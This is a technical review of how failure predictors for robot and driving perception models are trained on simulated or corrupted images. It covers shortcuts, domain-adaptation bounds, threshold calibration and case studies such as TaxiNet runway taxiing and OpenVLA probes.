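### What the predictor receives as input

A predictor that receives the raw image gets all the information the perception model had, including clues that the perception model's layers discard, such as a smear at the edge of the lens. It also gets traces of the software that made the image, such as the even speckle of synthetic noise or the spotless surfaces of rendered objects. These traces don't carry over from simulation to the street, although haze and darkness may carry over well.

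Another option is to give the predictor the perception model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. A perception model trained on real streets has learned to ignore much of the variation that doesn't affect its task, so some artefacts fade before they reach the predictor. Others survive, and a rendered street can produce unusual activations even where the output is right. Using activations also ties the predictor to one set of weights, because updating the perception model may change what its activations mean.

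A predictor can also work from the vision model's outputs alone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an object detector's results for abnormal sizes and positions, labels that flip between frames, and objects that suddenly disappear.

Some of these checks rely on geometry that is the same in simulation and in the real world. If a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1 metre above flat ground, the feet of a person Z metres away appear 1,000/Z pixels below the horizon, and a person 1.7 metres tall spans 1,700/Z pixels. The box around that person is therefore 1.7 times as tall as the gap between the horizon and the person's feet, at any distance. A detected "pedestrian" whose box is five times as tall as that gap would be 5 metres tall, so it is probably another object, such as a lamp post. The calculation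 doesn't use texture, so unrealistic rendering doesn't affect it, though a different camera height or a steep hill can. Confidence scores are less dependable, because a perception model may be more or less confident on rendered images than on photographs.

However, outputs leave out a lot of information. If a detector misses a cyclist on an otherwise empty street, its output is the same as for an empty street. An output-based predictor can detect the miss if the detector found the cyclist a moment earlier, but not if the detector never found him.

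### How shortcuts arise

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has no lasting link to failure. Training picks up shortcuts because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whatever the reason for the connection.

File handling can easily give the predictor a misleading clue. The clean photographs are JPEG files, and the corruption program compresses them a second time when it saves the altered versions. The vision model also fails more often on the altered images, so the marks of double compression predict failure, even if researchers label images by the model's errors. In service, the camera compresses every frame only once, so the predictor predicts no failure. Running the clean images through the same program with the corruption switched off removes the clue.

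Severity is a subtler shortcut because it really is related to failure. Suppose a perception model fails on 5%, 10%, 25%, 55% and 90% of images at severities 1 to 5, with equal numbers of images at each level. A predictor that measures only severity, and flags levels 4 and 5, catches 78% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 17%. Those figures look good, but the predictor ignores what is in the scene. On a clear day, when there is no corruption to detect, it misses every failure. Researchers can detect this shortcut by scoring the predictor separately within each severity level, where a predictor that measures only severity does no better than chance.

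Other shortcuts arise because the simulator lacks real sensor noise. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures*, Bedi (2026) used physical disturbances to make simulated robot arms fail, because a detector trained on edited labels would learn the editing rule. But some of the differences between successes and failures were only about one part in a thousand, which real sensor noise would hide.

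Researchers can also leave one type of corruption out of training and test on it, or test on fog generated by a different algorithm. A predictor that relies on one program's artefacts will do badly on these tests. The tests can't detect reliance on a cue that all the synthetic images share, such as the absence of a real camera's noise.

### The conditions for transfer

A predictor trained on manufactured data would work in the field if two conditions hold. The manufactured data must include every kind of image on which the robot fails in service, and a given image must have the same probability of failure in both settings. The proportions of images can differ, because cross-entropy is lowest when g predicts the correct failure probability for each image. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a predictor trained on too much fog and too little sun would still be right about both.

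Assuming that the link between image and failure stays the same is less demanding here than in many prediction problems. A perception model with fixed weights generally gives the same output for the same pixels, whether they came from a camera or a renderer, and the pixels usually determine whether that output is right. The link can still change if engineers update the perception model or alter the tolerance, or if the image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the output is right. In very thick fog, for example, a street with a pedestrian and a street without one can produce the same grey picture, and the perception model outputs "empty road" for both. How often that output is wrong depends on how often a pedestrian is present. If the simulator puts a pedestrian in half of its scenes, the output is wrong half the time, but if a pedestrian is present in only one real scene in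 50, it is wrong 2% of the time.

The less information the predictor receives, the more often a success and a failure give it the same input. A predictor that receives only the detector's outputs gets the same empty list whether the street is empty or the detector missed a cyclist, so its best possible score depends on how often cyclists appear. Using outputs reduces the visible difference between simulation and reality, but it makes the link between the predictor's input and failure more sensitive to the mix of scenes.

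The first condition is harder to satisfy and to check, because no two real images are identical and researchers have to decide how similar is similar enough. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a precise version. Write ε_M(g) for the share of manufactured images on which the predictor's flags are wrong and ε_F(g) for the same share in the field. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples,

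ε_F(g) ≤ ε_M(g) + ½·D + λ

D measures how different the two collections of images are. Two candidate predictors might disagree on 3% of the manufactured images and 20% of the field images, a gap of 17 percentage points. D is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of candidates. λ is the lowest combined error on the two collections that any single candidate achieves. If λ is large, no candidate suits both simulation and reality, and training on simulation can't be expected to find a good one.

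Researchers can estimate D without labelling any field images. They train another classifier to tell manufactured images from field images, considering only classifiers that separate images by whether two candidates disagree on them. If the best one is wrong on a share a of the manufactured images and a share b of the field images, then D = 2(1 − a − b). Guessing gives a + b = 1 and D = 0. A classifier that is wrong on only 5% of each gives D = 1.8, which adds 90 percentage points to the bound. With a manufactured error of 2% and λ of 1%, the bound on field error is 93%. Since rendered streets are often easy to tell from photographs, the bound will rarely give a useful guarantee.

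The omitted sample term is even worse for large networks because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of models can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each side, the term is more than 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

Even a small bound on the error rate wouldn't guarantee that the predictor catches failures, because rare failures contribute little to that rate. If 0.1% of frames are failures, a predictor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.1% and a recall of zero. To guarantee recall, researchers need to compare manufactured failures with field failures, excluding frames without failures, and this requires examples of field failures.

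The same theory shows how a few labelled field examples would help. If engineers train on a weighted mix of errors, with weight α on labelled field data and 1 − α on manufactured data, the mixed error differs from the field error by at most (1 − α)(½·D + λ). More weight on field data reduces the effect of the sim-to-real gap but makes the predictor depend on fewer examples. In an experiment on classifying the sentiment of texts, Ben-David and colleagues found that an intermediate weight beat using either source alone or counting all examples equally.

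### Outside the manufactured range

More simulated data can't make up for missing conditions for transfer. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for a learner that has labelled examples from one setting and only unlabelled examples from the setting where it will work. Success isn't guaranteed even if images relate to labels in the same way in both settings and the images look similar. It also isn't guaranteed if that relationship is the same and one predictor works well in both settings. The result holds for every learning algorithm and any number of examples.

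The simplest construction in the proof uses points on a line. The labelled training examples are all at odd positions and have the label 0, and the test examples are all at even positions. In one world the even points have the label 0, and in another they have the label 1. In both worlds the link between position and label is the same in training and testing, since no position occurs in both. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same predictor. Each answer that predictor gives at an even position is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its test error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

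A robot's version might involve low sun on wet cobbles, which the simulator does not model. In one possible world, the perception model's depth maps of such streets are wrong because the glare hides raised stones. In the other, the ground is flat and the depth maps are right. Both worlds have the same simulated training set, the same unlabelled photographs of wet cobbles and the same depth maps computed from them, and differ only in the true distances. A million more renderings of fog would not help tell the two worlds apart, but a few hundred measured distances on wet cobbles could.

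These theorems cover the worst case, and real streets aren't chosen to make a learner fail. Perception models often behave alike on similar images, so a predictor trained on fog may also give reasonable predictions in smoke. But relying on this similarity adds an assumption about the perception model and the street, which simulated data can't confirm outside the simulated range. The assumption can fail even for tiny changes, as it did on Hendrycks and Dietterich's nearly identical neighbouring frames.

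### Correcting for how rare failures are

A predictor that satisfies both conditions can still output misleading probabilities, because researchers rarely train on failures in their natural proportion. If one frame in 1,000 is a failure, a model that always predicts "no failure" already has a low loss, so researchers often discard successes until half the training examples are failures.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. For any image x,

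P(failure | x) / P(success | x) = [P(x | failure) / P(x | success)] × [P(failure) / P(success)]

The left side is the odds of failure given the image x. The first factor on the right is how many times as often x appears among failures as among successes, and discarding successes at random does not change it. The second factor is the odds of failure before seeing the image.

In a balanced training set the second factor is 1. A score of 90% means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the image is nine times as common among failures as among successes. In the field, with failures in 0.1% of frames, the second factor is 0.001/0.999, or 1/999. The odds of failure become 9/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

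| Score after balanced training | Probability with 0.1% failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

An operator who took a raw score of 90% at face value would overestimate the chance of failure by a factor of 100. The correction does not reorder the images, so the predictor separates failures from successes exactly as well as before. However, the correction does affect when the robot should stop. If a missed failure is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the robot should stop whenever the true odds of failure exceed 1 to 1,000, which corresponds to a raw score of about 50%. If a missed failure is only as bad as 10 needless stops, the raw threshold should be about 99%.

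The correction applies when researchers choose examples by outcome. It doesn't apply when failures are common because researchers added fog to half the images. Adding fog creates more foggy images but doesn't change the probability of failure for each one, so dividing their scores by 100 would understate the danger. Many training sets involve both steps, so researchers should record how many successes they discarded. The failure rate in the field is also uncertain and changes with the weather. If failures rise to 1% of frames on a foggy morning, the same raw score of 90% means a failure probability of about 8%.

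### Setting the threshold

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) examined how the held-out data in step 7 affects the threshold. The study tested 24 combinations of image classifier and monitor on nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three corruptions and three kinds of deliberate manipulation. For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds on four datasets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus that threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, and ordinary images plus all nine.

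They first chose thresholds by the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and so depends on how common failures are. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold made the monitor reject every image. They then tried repeating examples of the rarer class and replacing F1 with √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)), which does not depend on how common failures are.

Ordinary images plus the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Adding other threats made the thresholds worse, and with those threats included, adding the actual one made no significant difference because its examples were a small part of the mixture. When the threat was unknown, it was better to use ordinary images alone, with the measure that ignores proportions. In the example Dang and colleagues analysed, the varied threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which moved the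 threshold away from its best position.

The experiment suggests that a threshold set on a broad mix of corruptions may suit none of them well, and that engineers who know a robot will work in fog should set its threshold on fog. It doesn't show that synthetic failures are bad for training a predictor, because it used small images and monitors that never trained on failures.

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that guarantees a target recall, rather than searching for the best threshold. It uses a set of failures held out from training. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target is 90%. The predictor scores all 99, and the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. The score of a new failure from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions among the sorted scores: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Ten of these positions lie below the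 threshold, so the predictor catches the new failure with a probability of at least 90%.

Chakraborty and colleagues set the flagging threshold using n held-out failures and a permitted miss rate of α. They compute 1 − g(x) for each failure, sort the results from smallest to largest, and let q be the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They then flag an image when g(x) ≥ 1 − q. Guaranteeing 95% recall without flagging everything requires at least 19 failures, and 99.5% requires at least 199. The failures must come from separate episodes, not neighbouring frames of the same episode.

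The method's recall guarantee holds for any predictor, even one that outputs random scores. In that case, the threshold reaches 90% recall by flagging about 90% of all frames, so the guarantee has to come with a measured false alarm rate. The guarantee is also an average over all failures. If a tenth of them involve glare, the predictor can reach 90% recall by catching every other failure and missing all the glare.

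The step about the 100 positions requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new failure in with the calibration failures would make no statistical difference. Manufactured failures and field failures are not generally exchangeable. If the tenth-lowest score among the simulated fog failures is 0.40, and real glare failures score between 0.1 and 0.3, the predictor misses every glare failure, and the engineers can't tell from the calculation. In the runway study, Chakraborty and colleagues tested at a time of day missing from the calibration data, and recall averaged 99.2% against a target of 99.5%. The shortfall was small, but the test stayed within a single simulator. Collecting 199 separate field failures would restore the guarantee, but researchers turned to simulation because field failures are scarce.

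### Wide random variation

Robotics researchers address the coverage problem with domain randomization, varying the simulator widely in the hope that reality falls within the variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hypothesize in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

To test this, they trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. The training images were all crude renderings with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights and camera positions, and up to ten other objects as distractors. Although the renderings did not look realistic, the network's average error on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes was about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. A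 network trained to find a tin of Spam among simple shapes also succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with real food packages as distractors.

The same experiments show the limits of the method. The error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation and at least three times as large on real images. Performance fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of the training scenes, the error on real cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, while the error for an object alone on the table hardly changed. The random textures and lights did not make up for the missing clutter. Adding random noise to the images, the easiest variation to produce, made almost no difference.

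The argument is also weaker for failure predictors than for perception models. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides the properties that determine an image into relevant ones, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the label doesn't depend on the irrelevant properties, randomizing them during training encourages the network to ignore them. That suits a network that locates objects, since lighting doesn't change where an object is. But a failure label depends on light, texture and weather because these make the perception model fail, so a predictor that learned to ignore them would miss the failures they cause.

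A failure predictor should ignore how researchers made an image. They can randomize this by producing fog with several algorithms, imitating several cameras' image processing, and mixing rendered scenes with altered photographs. The predictor is then less likely to rely on any one program's artefacts, but still has to learn how fog causes failures.

Corrupting photographs provides only part of this variety. It can darken a cyclist, for example, but cannot move him behind a post. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes domain randomization, which can change the simulator's settings, from data augmentation, which alters only the finished observation.

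Randomizing a simulator widely doesn't remove the need for real measurements. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), practitioners usually build a simulator close to the real environment and calibrate it against the physical system before they randomize, so that the randomized versions cover what happens in reality.

The case for random variation is strongest for unusual combinations of familiar conditions. Suppose a failure occurs only when rain, darkness, motion blur and a dirty lens are each in the worst fifth of their range. If the simulator varies the four independently and uniformly, about one image in 625 will have this combination, so a set of 100,000 will contain about 160 examples even if no researcher thought of the combination in advance.

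## Predictors trained and tested in simulation

Researchers can use a simulator to test a failure predictor before trying it on real images. They train it in some rendered conditions, test it in others, and know the right answer for every frame. They can also replay a scene, which they can't do on a real road. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a car in the CARLA simulator relies on an object detector to brake for pedestrians. The researchers ran 53 simulations. They could repeat a drive from the same starting conditions with and without a monitor that stops the car, to see whether the monitor prevented an accident.

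In this design, the training and test images come from the same renderer, so a predictor can score well by using shortcuts that depend on that renderer. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, since a predictor that performs poorly on a new simulated runway is unlikely to do better on a real one.

### Finding every view that leads off the runway

Three linked studies follow this design from start to finish. They use TaxiNet, a neural network that guides a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. A virtual camera on the right wing films the runway. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A controller then sets the turn rate:

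turn rate = tan(−0.74·p − 0.44·θ)

The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 metres per second. At Grant County International Airport, it fails if it is 10 metres or more from the runway centreline.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, set out to find all starting states from which this happens. A state consists of the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway and its heading. Write l(x) = 10 − |p| for the margin that remains in state x. The smallest margin on the whole path that follows decides whether the state is safe. In discrete steps, with x′ as the state one step later and n as the number of steps left, that smallest margin is

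V(x, n) = min( l(x), V(x′, n − 1) )

An aircraft that starts 7 metres from the centreline has a margin of 3 metres. If it drifts out to 9.5 metres before turning back, V is 0.5 and the start is safe. If it drifts out to 10.2 metres, V is −0.2 and the start is in the failing set.

Computing V requires the controller's turn rate in every state, which depends on the camera image there. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered one image at each of about a million grid points, ran TaxiNet on the images, and computed V from the results. The calculation took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a full drive from every point would have taken 67.5 days, because each drive needs a new series of images.

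The failing set was unexpectedly large at one point along the runway, where TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. To check the cause, the researchers painted over the marking in the image, and the aircraft taxied normally. It also did so at night, when the marking was too dark to see. It took 145 random simulated drives on average to hit this failure once.

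They also calculated the failing set for an aircraft that always knows its exact position. Some starts still failed, because an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards can't turn in time. Perception therefore did not cause every failure in the set.

### Training on 240,000 views

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used the failing sets to label training images. They computed one set for each of 12 combinations of runway (three), time of day (9 am or 9 pm) and sky (clear or overcast). For each combination they drew 20,000 random states, rendered the view from each, and labelled the image a failure if the state lay in the failing set. This gave 240,000 images with no hand labelling. Fine-tuning an existing image classifier on them took about an hour on one graphics card.

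They tested the predictor at 5 p.m., a time of day not included in training, on the same three runways and on two new ones, at San Francisco and Newark. Recall ranged from 90.3% to 97.4%, and accuracy, the share of all views classified correctly, from 89.7% to 98.2%. Recall was lowest at San Francisco, but it was higher at Newark, the other new runway, than at Grant County, one of the training runways.

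At Grant County, at least, the new time of day was a milder test than it sounds, because the afternoon images differed from the training images but contained mostly the same kinds of failure. In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the failing set there was similar in the morning and the evening, although the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway in the evening. Clouds also made little difference, because TaxiNet works on a coarse, averaged version of the image in which the two skies look much alike.

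The predictor learned a subtler rule than "the edge is close", one that Gupta and colleagues had not programmed. It flagged one view by day but not a similar view at night, when lamps along the centreline help TaxiNet estimate its position.

They also tried labelling the images by perception error, marking every view on which TaxiNet's estimate differed from the aircraft's true position in the simulator by more than a threshold. These labels matched the failing set poorly at every threshold they tried. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors but left the runway after starting from others with small errors. An ensemble of five TaxiNet copies did no better, because the copies agreed on wrong answers in some failing states and disagreed in some safe ones.

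The comparison measured task failure, so it doesn't show that error-based labels are bad. They would still suit an engineer who wants to know when to distrust the camera, regardless of what the aircraft then does. Labels based on the failing set are valid only for one combination of network, controller and speed.

### More recall, more false alarms

Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small neural network that approximates V, trained on about a million sampled states for each runway. A grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal had needed about 24 million grid points, and computing the images and network outputs alone took six days. Chakraborty and colleagues again trained the new predictor on 240,000 images from 12 conditions and tested it on 120,000 others.

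By default, the predictor raised an alarm at a score of 0.5. To reach a recall of 99.5%, Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal calibration on 40,000 held-out images from the training conditions, which lowered the threshold to 0.019. They then recalibrated with images from the test conditions as well.

| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco (clear, overcast) |
|---|---|---|---|
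| Score of 0.5 | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8%, 82.1% |
| Calibrated on training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3%, 70.1% |
| Recalibrated with test images | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0%, 64.8% |

The study doesn't report false alarm rates, but its table allows a rough estimate. If a quarter of the views led off the runway, about the share in one Grant County case, the mean false alarm rate would have risen from about 7% to about 17%, with a gain of 1.5 percentage points in recall. At San Francisco under a clear sky, the recalibrated predictor would have flagged 44% of the safe views. Its accuracy there would have been 67%, compared with 75% for a predictor that never raised an alarm.

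Recalibration also needs labelled failures from the new airport. Generating them in X-Plane took a few hours of computing, but at a real airport they would be as scarce as other field failures. Chakraborty and colleagues call the added images "privileged" samples and leave further development of the method to future work.

### What the predictor missed

Both the 2023 and the 2024 predictors did poorly on one of the test runways, where yellow lines confused TaxiNet. No training runway had yellow lines. The studies give an example of these misses but don't count them, so a predictor with a mean recall of 98% can still miss most failures of one type. This coverage problem arose even though the renderer, aircraft, camera and perception model were the same in training and testing.

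Other errors clustered at the boundary of the failing set, where two nearly identical views can lead to different outcomes, with one aircraft grazing the edge and the other staying on the runway. A single image gives a predictor little information to tell these cases apart, so Gupta and colleagues suggest giving it the preceding images too.

None of the three studies tested on a photograph of a real runway. TaxiNet learned from X-Plane images, so its mistakes on rendered runways are genuine, but a network trained on real runways might make different ones. Chakraborty and colleagues say a key assumption of their method is that the simulator accurately reproduces visual conditions.

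### From alarms to fewer failures

An alarm helps only if the fallback works. In both studies, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, and TaxiNet resumed normal control at the next safe image. Slowing down helps because the aircraft turns more tightly at the same turn rate. At Grant County, the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24% in the 2023 version and to 14.83% in the 2024 version.

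That is a 42% reduction in the later version, so more than half the failing states still failed, even though the predictor flagged nearly all failing views. In some of these states, probably no steering could have saved the aircraft. The fallback also slows the aircraft gradually. At 25 images per second, an aircraft whose every image is flagged takes 20 seconds to stop and rolls 50 metres. The calculation of the failing set looked only 10 seconds ahead, so part of the improvement may come from slowed aircraft that had not yet reached the edge by then.

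A second fallback replaced TaxiNet's estimates with simulated satellite positioning whenever the predictor raised an alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this significantly reduced failing states, though a robot with a good second source of position might use that source all the time. The predictor slowed the whole system from 33 to 25 images per second, adding about 10 milliseconds per image.

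They also used the failing views to retrain TaxiNet. One round shrank the failing set by 20%, but in some states at Atlanta's airport the retrained network did worse than the original.

### Robot arms that wrongly report success

Exact labels from a simulator don't guarantee that the signals a predictor uses would exist on a real robot. Bedi examined this for false successes, episodes that a robot logs as successful although the task failed. Two simulated arms either passed a cube between them or inserted a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that had passed the robot's own check. The simulator's record of the object's true position showed that 238 of the cube episodes and 159 of the peg episodes were failures.

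One detector used 39 statistics of the arms' joint velocities. Another used the object's horizontal and vertical position and its area in pixels, all from the final camera image. Each was tested on 150 held-out episodes per task.

| Task | Recall from joint data | Recall from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

For the peg, these percentages correspond to 31 and 45 of 48 failures. The joint detector flagged 19 of the 102 real successes, and the image detector flagged only one.

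Bedi attributes much of the joint signal to the simulator's lack of sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, one velocity measure averaged 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The typical spread within each group was only about 0.001, so Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by that spread, was still large at 0.99. If noise widened the spread to 0.01, d would fall to about 0.1 and the two groups would overlap almost completely. Bedi therefore treats 97% and 65% as optimistic upper bounds.

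Two other features of the setup helped the joint detector. A badly passed cube changes the weight an arm carries, so the failure shows up in the arm's movement, and Bedi doesn't count such cases as truly silent failures. In the peg task, the scripted controller steers towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path shows how far the peg has moved. With a learned controller that relied on a camera, the path might not show this.

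Bedi concludes that detecting silent failures generally requires vision. However, the image detector's 94% may also be inflated, because it finds the object by its colour in a rendered picture without clutter or changing light, and the object's final position is almost the label itself. The study covers two tasks and one random seed, so the 14 peg failures that separate the detectors are limited evidence for a general claim about sensors.

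### Comparing sensors with one another

Rendering quality matters less if the monitor does not use the image. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compared four obstacle lists from the self-driving system Apollo, one each from a camera, a lidar and a radar, and one that fuses all three. Eighteen tests checked pairs of lists for a different number of obstacles, a position gap of at least 2.5 metres, or different classes for the same obstacle. A failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one.

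Antonante and colleagues built ten difficult scenes in the driving simulator LGSVL, at several times of day and in rain and fog. One recreated an accident in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. The simulator provided the true obstacles, which determined the labels. They collected 1,650 samples and used 80% for training. The monitors had to decide whether anything was wrong and identify which of 16 possible faults were present.

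| Monitor | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that blames the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Trained probabilistic model (factor graph) | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Trained graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 76.7% |

The factor graph identified faults in the sensors' outputs with 96.7% accuracy, the study's headline figure. But its recall was only 67%, and the accuracy is inflated because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The fixed rule found more faults but raised more false alarms.

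The fixed rule beat both trained models at plain detection. It raises an alarm as soon as any test fails, whereas the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Linking two successive moments raised the factor graph's detection accuracy to 81.6%, still below the rule's 85.3%. A robot that only has to decide whether to slow down may not need a trained model, but one that has to choose which sensor to ignore might.

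The trained models had an easy test in one respect, because near-copies of training moments could appear in the test set. Antonante and colleagues describe dividing the samples, not the scenes, between training and testing, and they took samples every 0.3 seconds. A separate scene, in which a deer crosses the road, was not used in training. The radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and the factor graph correctly raised an alarm. If all three sensors had missed the deer, all the object lists would have agreed and no test comparing them would have failed.

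### Holding out a whole type of disturbance

Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a failure predictor on one kind of image disturbance and tested it on another in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. The predictor monitored OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot-arm movements. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts on clean images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

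The researchers recorded OpenVLA's internal activations at every step and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step shortly before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other step, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also measured how much OpenVLA's movements varied when they slightly disturbed the image, and this measure scored 0.496.

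Mahato and Ren then applied the same probe, without retraining it, to attempts in which the image was shifted sideways or up and down. AUROC fell to 0.689 and average precision fell from 0.352 to 0.062. The probe still did better than chance, but it lost most of its advantage. Shifting the image also leaves a black strip along its edge, which makes it similar to the earlier disturbance, so blur or darkness might have been a harder test.

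Even the 0.972 is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe was trained and tested on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test attempts were near-repeats of the training attempts. Mahato and Ren also warn that it may track progress through the task. Some failures are logged only when time runs out, and for those, elapsed time alone would separate the last steps from the earlier ones.

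A third disturbance, which changed the image's colours, couldn't test the probe because no attempt failed under it. That is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures in 100 attempts on clean images, and it means the transfer result depends on a single pair of disturbances.

The probe would also have been a nuisance in use, because it issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed on clean images too. Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold on these same clean runs, so the figure might differ on new ones.

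Experiments with image classifiers suggest that how well a model does on a disturbance held out of training depends largely on which disturbance is chosen. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports that training on altered images helps most against corruptions that look similar, and that generalisation to dissimilar ones is often poor. In a small experiment, training with geometric changes such as rotation or shifting helped against motion blur, which was not used in training, but training with colour changes didn't. These networks classify objects rather than predict failures, but the same pattern would explain why a probe trained on a black rectangle keeps some of its skill on a shifted image. If a failure predictor trained on motion blur does well on zoom blur, that is therefore little evidence of how it will do in fog.

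## Predictors trained on manufactured failures and tested on real images

Simulation can show that failures are predictable, but a robot needs a predictor that works on images from a real camera. In an early test, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, trained a failure predictor entirely on images from a video-game engine and ran it on KITTI, recordings from a car on real roads. The failures were cars that an object detector missed. The test left out false detections, which are easier to notice because a test vehicle brakes or swerves for a car that isn't there.

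### Missed cars, learned from a game

Object detectors often find a car in one image and miss it in a nearly identical next one. Ramanagopal and colleagues look for such inconsistencies in two ways. First, a tracker follows the patch of pixels around each detected car from frame to frame. If no detection overlaps the tracker's box by at least half, the box becomes a suspected miss. Second, they compare images from two cameras mounted side by side. Software computes how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, uses these shifts to move the right camera's detections into the left image, and marks every moved box that has no matching detection there.

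Some of these suspicions are wrong, because the tracker has drifted or because the car is hidden from one of the cameras. The failure predictor, a random forest that takes a vote among many decision trees, therefore classifies each suspicion as right or wrong. It was trained on 12 rendered driving sequences, for which the game engine supplied the true position of every car. The detectors were trained on a separate set of game images. The failures came from ordinary traffic, first in the game and later on the road, without added fog or blur.

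Ramanagopal and colleagues tested three object detectors on 92 further game sequences and on KITTI, using KITTI's labels only for scoring. The table compares the classifier's average precision with that of a baseline that flags every suspicion.

| Source of suspicions | Detector | Game: flag all | Game: classifier | KITTI: flag all | KITTI: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | SSD | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
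| Tracker | Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Tracker | RRC | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Two cameras | SSD | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Two cameras | Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Two cameras | RRC | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The best average precision, 0.94 for RRC, is only 0.07 above the baseline of flagging every suspicion. That baseline's average precision equals the share of suspicions that are real misses, so 87% of the tracker's suspicions about RRC were correct without the classifier. The classifier helped much more with the weakest detector, SSD, raising average precision from 0.65 to 0.87.

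The scores are mostly higher on KITTI than in the game, but suspicions were also usually right more often on KITTI, which raises every score regardless of how well the classifier works. Ramanagopal and colleagues suggest that the game was harder because it contains many small and half-hidden cars that KITTI's scoring ignores. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the classifier closed. With the tracker, it closed 58% to 70% of the gap in the game and 54% to 72% on KITTI, so it worked nearly as well on real images. With two cameras, it closed 57% to 63% in the game but only 44% for SSD and 37% for RRC on KITTI, possibly because the researchers built the game's stereo images from its depth data and filled in the holes, so matching errors in the game may differ from those between two real cameras.

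The classifier's input probably explains much of this success. For each suspicion, it received 11 numbers instead of pixels (12 with the tracker), such as the position and size of the box, its confidence, and how many other boxes overlapped it and by how much. Ramanagopal and colleagues measured positions from the camera's centre of projection and scaled them to keep them comparable between cameras. Unrealistic rendering can affect these numbers only through the detector and the tracker. With the tracker, the most useful inputs were the overlap and confidence of neighbouring tracks, although confidence can shift between rendered images and photographs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for transferring a predictor that uses a detector's outputs, but it provides little evidence about one that uses images.

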